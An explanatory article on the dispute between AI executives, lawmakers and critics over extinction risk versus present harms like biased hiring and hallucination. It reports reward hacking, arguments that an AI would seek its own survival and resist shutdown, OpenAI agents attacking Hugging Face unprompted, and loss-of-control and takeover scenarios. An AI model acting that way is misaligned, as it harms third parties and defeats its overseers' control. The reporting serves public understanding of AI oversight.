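# How AI company leaders and policymakers disagree over existential risk and present harms such as discrimination and hallucination

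## The two kinds of risk and how the dispute became public

Lawmakers, researchers and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) mostly agree that the technology poses risks, but they disagree about which risks to address first. Several heads of the companies with the most capable systems have warned that a future system could cause a catastrophe or human extinction. Many lawmakers and civil-rights groups want to start with harms that AI systems already cause, such as unfairly rejecting job applicants or inventing facts. Some executives and investors think neither concern justifies much regulation.

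Academics were having this argument long before it became public. In *How Worried Should We Be About AI's Threat to Humanity?*, a September 2023 Wall Street Journal report published in Mint, the Berkeley professor Steven Weber recalled a 2015 meeting on the sidelines of a conference at Google where he thought two groups might come to blows. One argued for dealing with bias. The other replied that with humanity's future at stake, nobody should worry about a quarter-point difference in a mortgage rate.

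### What the terms mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large damage from one event. When legislators define catastrophic risk in statutes, they set thresholds such as 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people with an AI-designed poison would be catastrophic but far from existential.

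The argument that AI could pose an existential risk starts from a fault that simple systems already show. Developers train a program to raise a score, and it learns to do so in a way they never intended. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, gives the example of a program in a computer racing game that collected points by going in circles instead of heading for the finish. This is harmless in a game, but Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, worries about the same fault in a system that outperforms people at most things. He argues that such a system would develop intermediate goals of its own, and that the most dangerous of these would be its own survival, since it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. Researchers call the work of keeping a system's goals in line with human intentions "alignment". AI could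 also lead to catastrophe without a runaway system, for example if a person used a model to help make a biological weapon.

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause. One is algorithmic discrimination, when the use of an automated system leads to unjustified worse treatment or results for people in a legally protected group. Another is hallucination, when a language model (a program that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT) produces fluent text that is false or fabricated but presented as fact. Journalists often call these harms "near-term" and extinction "long-term". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to both labels in *Views on AI aren't binary*, because bias will be around for the foreseeable future and a loss of control over AI could do serious damage within a decade.

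A hiring model can discriminate even if nobody gives it the applicants' race or sex. Suppose a company trains one on ten years of its own applications, each marked with whether managers hired the person. Training adjusts the model until its scores match those past decisions as closely as possible. If the managers used to pass over qualified women, the model will reproduce that. Deleting the column for sex doesn't help much, because other entries carry the same information, such as a women's college, a two-year gap in employment, or a sport that few men play. Statisticians call these proxy variables, and in a segregated city a postcode works as one for race. The model can also have too little data about a group. If only 40 of 5,000 past applicants came from some group, the model has few examples to learn from, and its scores for that group will probably be less accurate. According to Mint,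 AI ethicists have shown historical data carrying past discrimination into decisions on hiring, housing and criminal sentencing.

US employment law calls one form of this disparate impact, in which a rule or tool that is neutral on its face produces markedly worse results for a protected group. An investigator can look for it using only the outcomes. Suppose a screening model passes 100 of 200 white applicants to the interview stage and 30 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.6. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact, and the model would have had to pass 40 of the Black applicants to reach 0.8. A low ratio alone doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. With ten applicants in each group, five passes against three would also give 0.6, and chance could easily explain that difference.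 An employer can also defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires.

Hallucination comes from the way language models produce text. In written testimony excerpted in beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described current models as large statistical prediction machines that work rather like a phone's auto-complete. The model calculates which word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Its basic training rewards matching text that people have written and doesn't check whether a sentence is true. For facts that appear thousands of times in the training text, the likely continuation is usually correct. For an obscure fact, there may be almost nothing to match, but the model has still learned that an address has a number and a street and that a citation has a newspaper and a headline, so it fills in those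 details as fluently as when it is right.

Two examples come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the transcript of a hearing held in May 2023. Senator Amy Klobuchar's office asked ChatGPT for a tweet telling voters in Bloomington, Minnesota, where to go if the lines at their polling place were long. The draft sent them to 1234 Elm Street, a made-up address. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, described a chatbot's false accusation of sexual harassment against a law professor, which cited a Washington Post article that did not exist.

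### The pause letter and the reply

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Two weeks after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March, though the institute seems to have published it on the 28th. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

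The letter reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange it quickly. It also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and responded, "That point is now." The demand was narrower than many headlines implied. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

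Fortune (2023) reported that the more than 1,100 early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The list later passed 30,000 names. Some early signatures were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relayed a report that pranksters had signed for Xi Jinping and for Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, after which the institute began to verify signatures.

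The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the hazards of ever larger language models. The title compares such models to parrots because they string together probable words without reference to meaning. Four of the people who wrote the paper, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter. DAIR (2023), a research institute that Gebru founded, published their reply on 31 March. They accused the drafters of steering attention towards imaginary "powerful digital minds". They argued that companies were already exploiting workers and taking other people's data, that synthetic media was spreading, and that power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now, and called it a dangerous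 ideology.

They wanted regulation that would make AI companies document and disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them responsible for what their products put out. They also wanted the people worst affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work had gone into training data, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering models' output. Mitchell made the moral objection to Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also pointed out that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4".

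In their reply, the four researchers overstated one point by writing that the letter dealt with none of the ongoing harms. They agreed with its proposal for watermarks to tell real from synthetic media, which directly concerns one of the harms they listed. Both documents called for government action and objected to leaving the decisions to technology executives. But a six-month halt to training would not have helped a job applicant whom an existing system had already rejected, and disclosure of training data would not by itself stop anyone from building a system they could not control.

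### Three witnesses, three worries

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony from Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a statement about algorithmic bias and disinformation in what sounded like his own voice, then revealed that ChatGPT had written the statement and software had cloned his voice.

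Altman named his greatest fear only after being pressed. Blumenthal quoted his earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about employment and was mostly optimistic. Marcus, answering the same question, said he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear and noted that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said he feared the industry would do significant harm to the world and that the technology could go "quite wrong", but he did not mention extinction.

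Altman proposed a new agency to license models above a certain level of capability, with safety tests and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. He suggested requiring licenses for models that could help create new biological agents or manipulate what people believe. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked how licensing would work, he said he wanted it less for existing models than for the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that matches people across most intellectual work. He also raised a more immediate risk, telling Senator Josh Hawley that, with an election a year away, the use of models to manipulate and misinform people was among his greatest concerns.

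Montgomery began with the risks of bias, misinformation and misuse. IBM wanted what she called precision regulation, which would set rules for particular uses of AI, strictest for the riskiest uses, rather than regulate the technology itself. A company using AI for a high-risk purpose would have to assess the system's effects and show how it performed on tests for bias. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so, which visibly astonished him. She argued that existing regulators could act in their own fields, and she did not want to slow down rules for "real risks right now". Under gentler questioning from Senator Cory Booker, she agreed that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency as well.

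Marcus worried most about unreliability. He expected persuasive lies on a scale nobody had seen before, with consequences for elections, markets and courts, and he described a chatbot that seemed to have played a part in a user's suicide. He asked for a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and for a monitoring agency that could recall products. He thought AGI might be 50 years off, but he told the senators that safety research had to cover both the short and long term.

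The senators also had different worries, and they did not divide neatly by party. Blumenthal, a Democrat, called mass unemployment his biggest nightmare and listed housing discrimination among the harms already visible. Alex Padilla, another Democrat, asked about fairness for people who use languages other than English and warned against forgetting the older AI systems behind the new chatbots. Graham, a Republican, wanted a licensing agency like the one for nuclear power plants. John Kennedy, also a Republican, asked the witnesses to assume both that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone and that Congress, not understanding the technology, might damage it with bad rules.

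### The extinction statement

Two weeks later, Altman's name appeared on a blunter statement, a single sentence released on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, so the heads of three leading AI companies had jointly and publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction. Other signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who had left Google that year to talk more freely about AI's risks. The center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leaders from Meta had signed. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories at launch.

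The sentence contains no policy, no date and no account of how extinction would come about, and this was partly deliberate. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped organise it, told the Wall Street Journal that people who raised the subject had risked mockery and damage to their careers, and he wanted them to know they were in good company. A bare sentence is easy for many people to sign but commits them to very little. The organisers also acknowledged present harms. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named misinformation among the immediate risks in the same press release, which called it crucial to address the damage people were already feeling.

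Critics were not reassured. Marcus told CNN that some executives were probably frightened by what they had unleashed, while others might be using abstract possibilities to draw attention away from immediate ones. He saw convincing misinformation, and what it could do to democracy, as the biggest immediate threat. Bender was harsher, arguing that companies could go on taking data and exploiting workers for longer while regulators looked at "imaginary science fiction scenarios". She said lawmakers might also come to believe that only the people selling the technology understood it well enough to help write the rules. She asked why executives who honestly expected extinction did not stop. CNN observed that many of them were racing to put the technology into products for billions of people.

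Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former AI researcher at Google, made a similar case in Berlin on 5 June. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, reported her view that theoretical threats were diverting attention from bias, disinformation and mass surveillance, and that there was no evidence that AI was on the brink of "malevolent superintelligence". When he asked her about good uses of current AI, she would not concede that there were any, at least while the companies' incentives stayed as they were. That same month, Altman rejected the idea that the call for regulation was a clever manoeuvre, saying it was "just not how we think".

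### Divisions within industry and government

The dispute does not divide neatly between executives and politicians, or between companies and their critics. Altman and Montgomery both spoke for large AI companies and disagreed about what to regulate. Leahy runs an AI company and fears extinction, but he distrusts the bigger firms' expressions of concern as much as Bender does. "Watch the hands, not the mouth," he told the Wall Street Journal. The day after Whittaker's speech, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay urging everyone to build AI as fast as they could. He suspected, as some of the industry's sharpest critics do, that regulation in the name of existential risk would protect the established companies, but he wanted far less regulation than those critics did. Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, signed the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, while Padilla and others in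 the Senate put their questions about bias first.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to one factual disagreement. People who work on alignment tend to think that someone will eventually build autonomous systems that nobody can control, while people who work on AI ethics tend to think the chance of this happening in the foreseeable future is close to zero. The two groups also disagree over values, specifically whether to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, or to first help those who already carry most of the burden. Neither disagreement forces anyone to choose only one concern, and both groups support many of the same policies.

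Some people hold both concerns. Some researchers who fear catastrophe think it could come from a harm that AI ethics researchers already study, such as large-scale disinformation that topples a government or starts a war. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who worked on AI ethics at the University of Edinburgh, also signed the extinction statement. She told the Wall Street Journal she hoped the two communities could be convinced that, deep down, they were worried about the same sort of things.

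## Executives who put catastrophic risk first

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and all four have signed warnings that such systems could lead to disaster. Amodei has made this argument at the greatest length, publishing four long essays in 2026. By September he was asking the industry to slow down.

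### The argument

The argument starts with the speed of progress. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalled that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models become more capable as developers use more computing power to train them. If the pattern holds for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He says more than a decade of evidence supports the pattern, but his forecast depends on the pattern continuing, which past evidence can't guarantee.

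AI also does a growing share of building AI. A model that speeds up research brings the next model sooner, which can speed up research again, a loop the industry calls recursive self-improvement. Suppose a lab takes twelve months to develop a new generation of models and six months to study how each generation behaves. If AI cuts development to four months but the study still takes six, the lab will finish each new generation before it understands the last one.

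The companies disagree about how far recursive self-improvement has gone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote on 12 September that it was starting to happen across the industry. Three days earlier, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane (2026), had written in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the fully autonomous kind "is not happening today", although OpenAI's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) could already do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, since Lehane was describing a process with no people in it and Amodei was describing the early stages.

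Nobody has shown that they can reliably control such systems. Amodei's main example was an incident earlier in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

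These executives also argue that some harms can't be undone. An employer can withdraw a biased hiring tool and a court can award compensation, even if both come too late for some applicants, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading or switch off a system that has learned to prevent shutdown. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, compared this reasoning to Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which held that a government had to act on even a remote threat if the consequences would be terrible enough.

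Finally, Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei thinks AI could go from "an amusing toy" to his country of geniuses in that time. To prevent harm, lawmakers would therefore have to start on legislation before any has happened.

In January 2026, Semafor reported, Amodei listed several ways powerful AI could lead to disaster: the AI might seize power, an autocratic state might use it for repression, or an individual might use it to make a biological weapon. Only the first requires a system that escapes its developers' control, so someone who dismisses that danger could still want tests for the biological weapons risk. But the case for slowing down the whole industry depends much more on loss of control and on AI speeding up its own development, which are the risks skeptics find least convincing.

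### The odds they give

In 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Amodei's company, Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the risk of mass extinction over the next decade was above 10%. Amodei's phrase could cover a lasting dictatorship as well as extinction, so the two estimates are compatible.

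There are no past cases from which to calculate either number, so both are best read as a measure of how worried the two men are. Sanger and Volz, who reported Hubinger's estimate, added that it was impossible to know whether it was right.

Musk told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", and Altman told the United Nations in September 2026 that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Neither said in these remarks how likely he thought this was. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies were in effect describing a game of Russian roulette. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the chance of death is 1 in 6. Amodei's estimate is higher, though he wasn't talking only about death.

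In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems and how governments oversee them, and that the right choices could make it very small. This doesn't contradict his earlier 1 in 4 estimate if he meant it as a forecast of what people will actually do. But it makes the estimate hard to check, because he could credit good choices if no disaster happens.

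### How Amodei came to ask for a slowdown

Amodei has been asking for regulation since at least July 2023, when he testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the regulation he wants has changed a lot. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already believed that AI might one day help produce biological weapons that threatened millions of people, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Amodei feared that a detailed law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, so Anthropic settled on transparency laws, which would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use that evidence to write stricter rules. Anthropic backed laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois.

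By June 2026 he thought the evidence was sufficient. He pointed mainly to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to attack computer systems he considered a risk to banks, infrastructure and national security. He now wanted the government to regulate the most capable models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with technical tests and the power to block or reverse a release. He added that stronger measures might be needed if AI came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft.

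Three months later he went further still. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in September, and he proposed to do it in three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, on a permanent basis. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.
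2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

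The steps don't have to happen in that order, but the first makes the others more credible, because outsiders have little reason to trust a company's promise to slow down if they can't check it.

Amodei wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the pause letter called for one, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, and studying their alignment was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models show real misbehaviour that researchers can study, so an extra year or two would be valuable. On this reasoning, the useful time to slow down begins when models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them and ends when they become too dangerous to study safely. That period could be short, and Amodei is trusting the industry to recognise it.

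Amodei still opposes a complete halt. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi, who is more worried than Amodei, found no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. The complaint is fair, and it concerns the most important of the three reasons, because AI's benefits and the rivalry with China would be weak arguments for building it if it can't yet be built safely.

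### OpenAI's changes of emphasis

OpenAI has changed direction more than once. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. Axios (2025) observed that by March 2025 the leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about the policies they needed to keep growing and beat China. In April 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* (Angelo, 2026) reported that Lehane, the policy chief, was asking industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric while some of them were facing personal attacks.

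The emphasis then moved back towards regulation. On 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on the most capable models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) noted that it came out a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. In September Lehane called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them and attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* added that several of OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue.

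When Amodei published his September essay, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman said the subject had dominated recent discussions at OpenAI and promised to let in outside evaluators.

Even so, OpenAI has not returned to the licensing system Altman proposed in 2023, under which a developer would need permission before releasing a powerful model. In its June agenda, OpenAI wanted Congress to require that models be tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates them, but not that they pass. Lehane came closer to licensing in his September post. He wanted governments to establish "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but did not propose who would enforce them.

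### Where the four part company

Musk responded to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right." He had already supported caution by signing the pause letter in 2023. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. This is a much weaker measure than the one Amodei had in mind. The agents that alarmed Amodei broke into other companies' systems during tests. Withholding a model from customers doesn't affect what it does inside the lab, which is why he wants evaluators to look at training.

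Hassabis says the least in this exchange. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary on the essay, Alberto counted him among the essay's supporters. Hassabis runs a laboratory inside Google, a much larger company. When the White House drew up a voluntary accord on AI safety later that month, Altman, Amodei and Musk signed for their companies, while Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, signed for Google.

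Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed Amodei's whole plan. The only specific commitment Altman and Amodei share is to use outside evaluators, and this has proved difficult. thezvi judged that by November the labs were doing good things but were not giving evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property.

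### At the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the UN Security Council, which had first met on AI's risks in 2023. Amodei told the council that AI, "if managed poorly", could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that he asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify the results, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. He also promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe.

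Altman spoke more about power, arguing that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone and that no person, company or country should be able to use the strongest models to impose its worldview on everyone else. According to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026), he warned the industry against accepting too much risk just because the benefits seemed too great to delay. He also warned against "blind optimism" and "doomerism", and said OpenAI would look for a middle path.

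Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face who also spoke, drew a different lesson from the attack on his company. He said it had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. He wanted more open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. Yoshua Bengio shares the executives' fears but rejected their explanation for why they keep building AI. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quoted him telling the council that "the race is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it.

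Bengio's objection matters because so much of Amodei's position rests on competition. Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and he argues that if careful companies stopped, less careful ones or authoritarian governments would take the lead. That may be true of any single company, but it is less convincing when applied to the leading companies together, since they set the pace. Amodei in effect admits this in his second step.

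### The laws Anthropic and OpenAI want

In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed government requirements for developers that build models taking more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A developer below both financial thresholds would be exempt even if its models exceeded the computing threshold. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capability might eventually work better.

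The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen any of the other three. A developer would test for each of them and publish a safety framework describing its methods. With each major release, it would also publish a system card, which describes the model's tests and limitations. Every six months, it would publish a report on its overall risks. It would have to tell the government about a serious incident within 15 days.

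Anthropic doesn't think companies should assess their own work. Within six months of the law taking effect, each developer would have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would see the full risk report, including the parts the public version leaves out, and would publish any disagreement with it. Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

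The framework is more tentative than Amodei's comparison with aircraft about whether the government can stop a release. Anthropic believes there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous models. It offers legislators a range of options and suggests that governments could begin with a lighter version. An agency could prohibit further releases if a developer skipped its evaluation, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court first, and under another, it couldn't act on its own assessment of the risk. These two limits would make it harder for a government to punish a company for political reasons, but an agency bound by both would depend heavily on the evaluators.

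In November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law. Two of them, risk assessments and audits, were already in the June framework. The three new ones were evaluators embedded in the companies, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a duty to pace development.

Lehane's proposals on behalf of OpenAI overlap with much of this. He asked Congress for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules on reporting incidents, and shared ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. If a model broke into another organisation's systems during development, the developer would have to notify the victim promptly. The rules would cover only the few well-funded labs with the most capable systems, and Lehane did not want them to restrict open models indirectly. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned rather than wait for a perfect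 bill.

The companies differ more clearly on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In its June agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported preempting state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. In September, Lehane encouraged states to keep legislating until such a framework existed, hoping that Congress would later adopt their common rules. He calls this approach "reverse federalism". Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals, and only for the specific functions that the law took over. By November, Amodei wanted any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

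### Where bias and false output fit in

Anthropic's four risks do not include discrimination or hallucination. An employer's hiring model would need only a tiny fraction of the computing power that brings a developer under the framework, and its developer would probably fall far short of the financial thresholds too. Unlike Montgomery of IBM, Amodei would put the new binding rules on the most powerful models, whatever people use them for. In many of the fields that AI is likely to speed up, he worries more about regulators causing delay than about their missing serious risks. He wrote that with new medicines in mind, so it doesn't show what he thinks about hiring software.

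He does take other present and near-term harms seriously. In his June essay he discussed job losses at length, along with responses such as wage insurance and, if necessary, long-term income support. He also warned that AI could piece together the intimate details of every citizen's life from widely available information. That concern is closely related to mass surveillance, which Meredith Whittaker said the extinction debate was obscuring.

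OpenAI's agenda covers more of the harms that people already experience. The company asks for laws to protect teenagers who use chatbots, and for bans on sexual images made without consent and on using AI-generated content to mislead voters. The agenda has no heading for hallucination or for discrimination in hiring, lending or housing, though OpenAI describes the list as "not exhaustive".

The agenda touches on one kind of false output, which is wrong information about voting. ChatGPT invented a polling place in 2023, and OpenAI now reports that it works with election authorities to help provide accurate voting information. OpenAI wants the law to prohibit people from deliberately deceiving voters, but its partnership with election authorities carries no penalty if its own model still gives wrong answers. In this case, at least, the company treats accuracy as a matter of product quality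 rather than law.

These documents show where the companies want legislators to spend their effort. They don't mention discrimination, but that doesn't prove that engineers ignore it, since a list of policy requests is weak evidence of how much work a company does on its products. Someone rejected by a biased screening tool would gain very little from either proposal, but wouldn't lose much under the text as written, because OpenAI wants to override only state laws that deal with the same frontier risks, and Anthropic would explicitly leave other state laws in force, along with the right to sue under them.

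## Executives who put present uses first or reject the alarm

Many AI executives don't want the federal rules that Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for, but they disagree with Amodei for different reasons. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wants governments to deal with harms people already suffer instead of debating extinction. Montgomery of IBM wants laws about what people use AI for, a position that doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the predictions of doom are wrong. The computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng holds all three views.

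### Present harms first

In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, Gomez told the Financial Times that a takeover by superintelligent AI was extremely unlikely, according to Mollman (2023) in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd use of our time'*. He thought two other dangers were more pressing.

Gomez was concerned about bot farms, networks of automated accounts that readers can't tell from people. If thousands of these accounts repeat the same claim, it looks as though everyone agrees, and he thought people then drift towards the apparent consensus because "we're herd animals". He wanted social networks to verify which users are human so that people could filter out the bots. He was also concerned about medical advice from chatbots that hallucinate, and said nobody should offer such advice without a doctor's oversight.

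The case for putting present harms first is that lawmakers have limited time and can check whether a rule on those harms works. A regulator can count fake accounts before and after a verification rule, but can't measure in the same way whether a law has made extinction less likely. Gomez's argument requires only that extinction be unlikely enough that lawmakers' time is better spent elsewhere. That claim would be hard to defend if the chance of a very bad outcome were 1 in 4, as Amodei estimates.

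Gomez took the same message to the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit* reported that he hoped talk of extinction would not dominate and promised to push for attention to "practical, near-term harms". Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration there warning of "catastrophic harm", though official summaries of the closed sessions also mentioned civil rights and fairness. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thought the quarrel was "starting to melt away" because people who feared a loss of control had realised they needed the critics of present harms as allies.

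In September 2026, Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that concern about existential risk was again overshadowing present dangers, such as military AI systems that people already use to kill.

In these interviews, Gomez put present harms first but left out discrimination. He talked about disinformation and bad medical advice, not the biased hiring or lending that a civil-rights group would raise. Cohere sells to businesses rather than to the public, so rules on social networks and consumer chatbots would fall mostly on other companies, though that doesn't make his worries less real.

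### Rules for uses, not models

In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) defended "precision regulation", IBM's proposal to regulate particular uses of AI, by comparing the technology to a wrench. People use wrenches to assemble both desks and aeroplanes, and the safety rules for an aeroplane depend on its purpose, not on the wrench.

Under her plan, Congress would first define which uses are high-risk. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would face light rules, while a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job would face strict ones. Besides the impact assessment and bias tests she outlined at the hearing, a company with a high-risk system would have to keep monitoring and retesting it. In *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from IBM's policy staff, Hagemann and Leclerc (2023) also call for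 bias tests before deployment and during use. If a screening model passed 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, testing before deployment would reveal that gap before the model rejected any real applicants.

Ng made a similar argument to a US Senate forum in late 2023. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a car or a weapon. He objected to judging a model's danger by the computing power used to train it, as a recent White House order had done, and likened this to judging a motor's danger by its horsepower, since a small model can also give bad medical advice. He wanted applications to be regulated according to their risk and the number of people they reach, so that a company chatting with 100 million users would face more scrutiny than a research project with 100.

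Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, compared AI to the programming language C when discussing the EU's AI Act, which his company was lobbying to change. People can write malware in C, he argued, but governments ban the malware, not the language (quoted in Willison, 2023).

Regulating uses has an advantage for people facing discrimination. Anthropic's proposed thresholds would not cover a biased hiring model, but a rule about hiring software would, whatever the model's size. Regulating uses also spares small developers and open-source projects from foreseeing everything that strangers might do with their models.

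However, it depends on application makers being able and willing to make their products safe. Mistral's first model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which its main competitors' models refused to do. In Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), Mensch said this was deliberate. He thought it best for model companies to build a model that could answer anything and give application makers the tools to restrict it. This works for an honest business, but someone who wants to make a bomb can use the model directly, without the restrictions.

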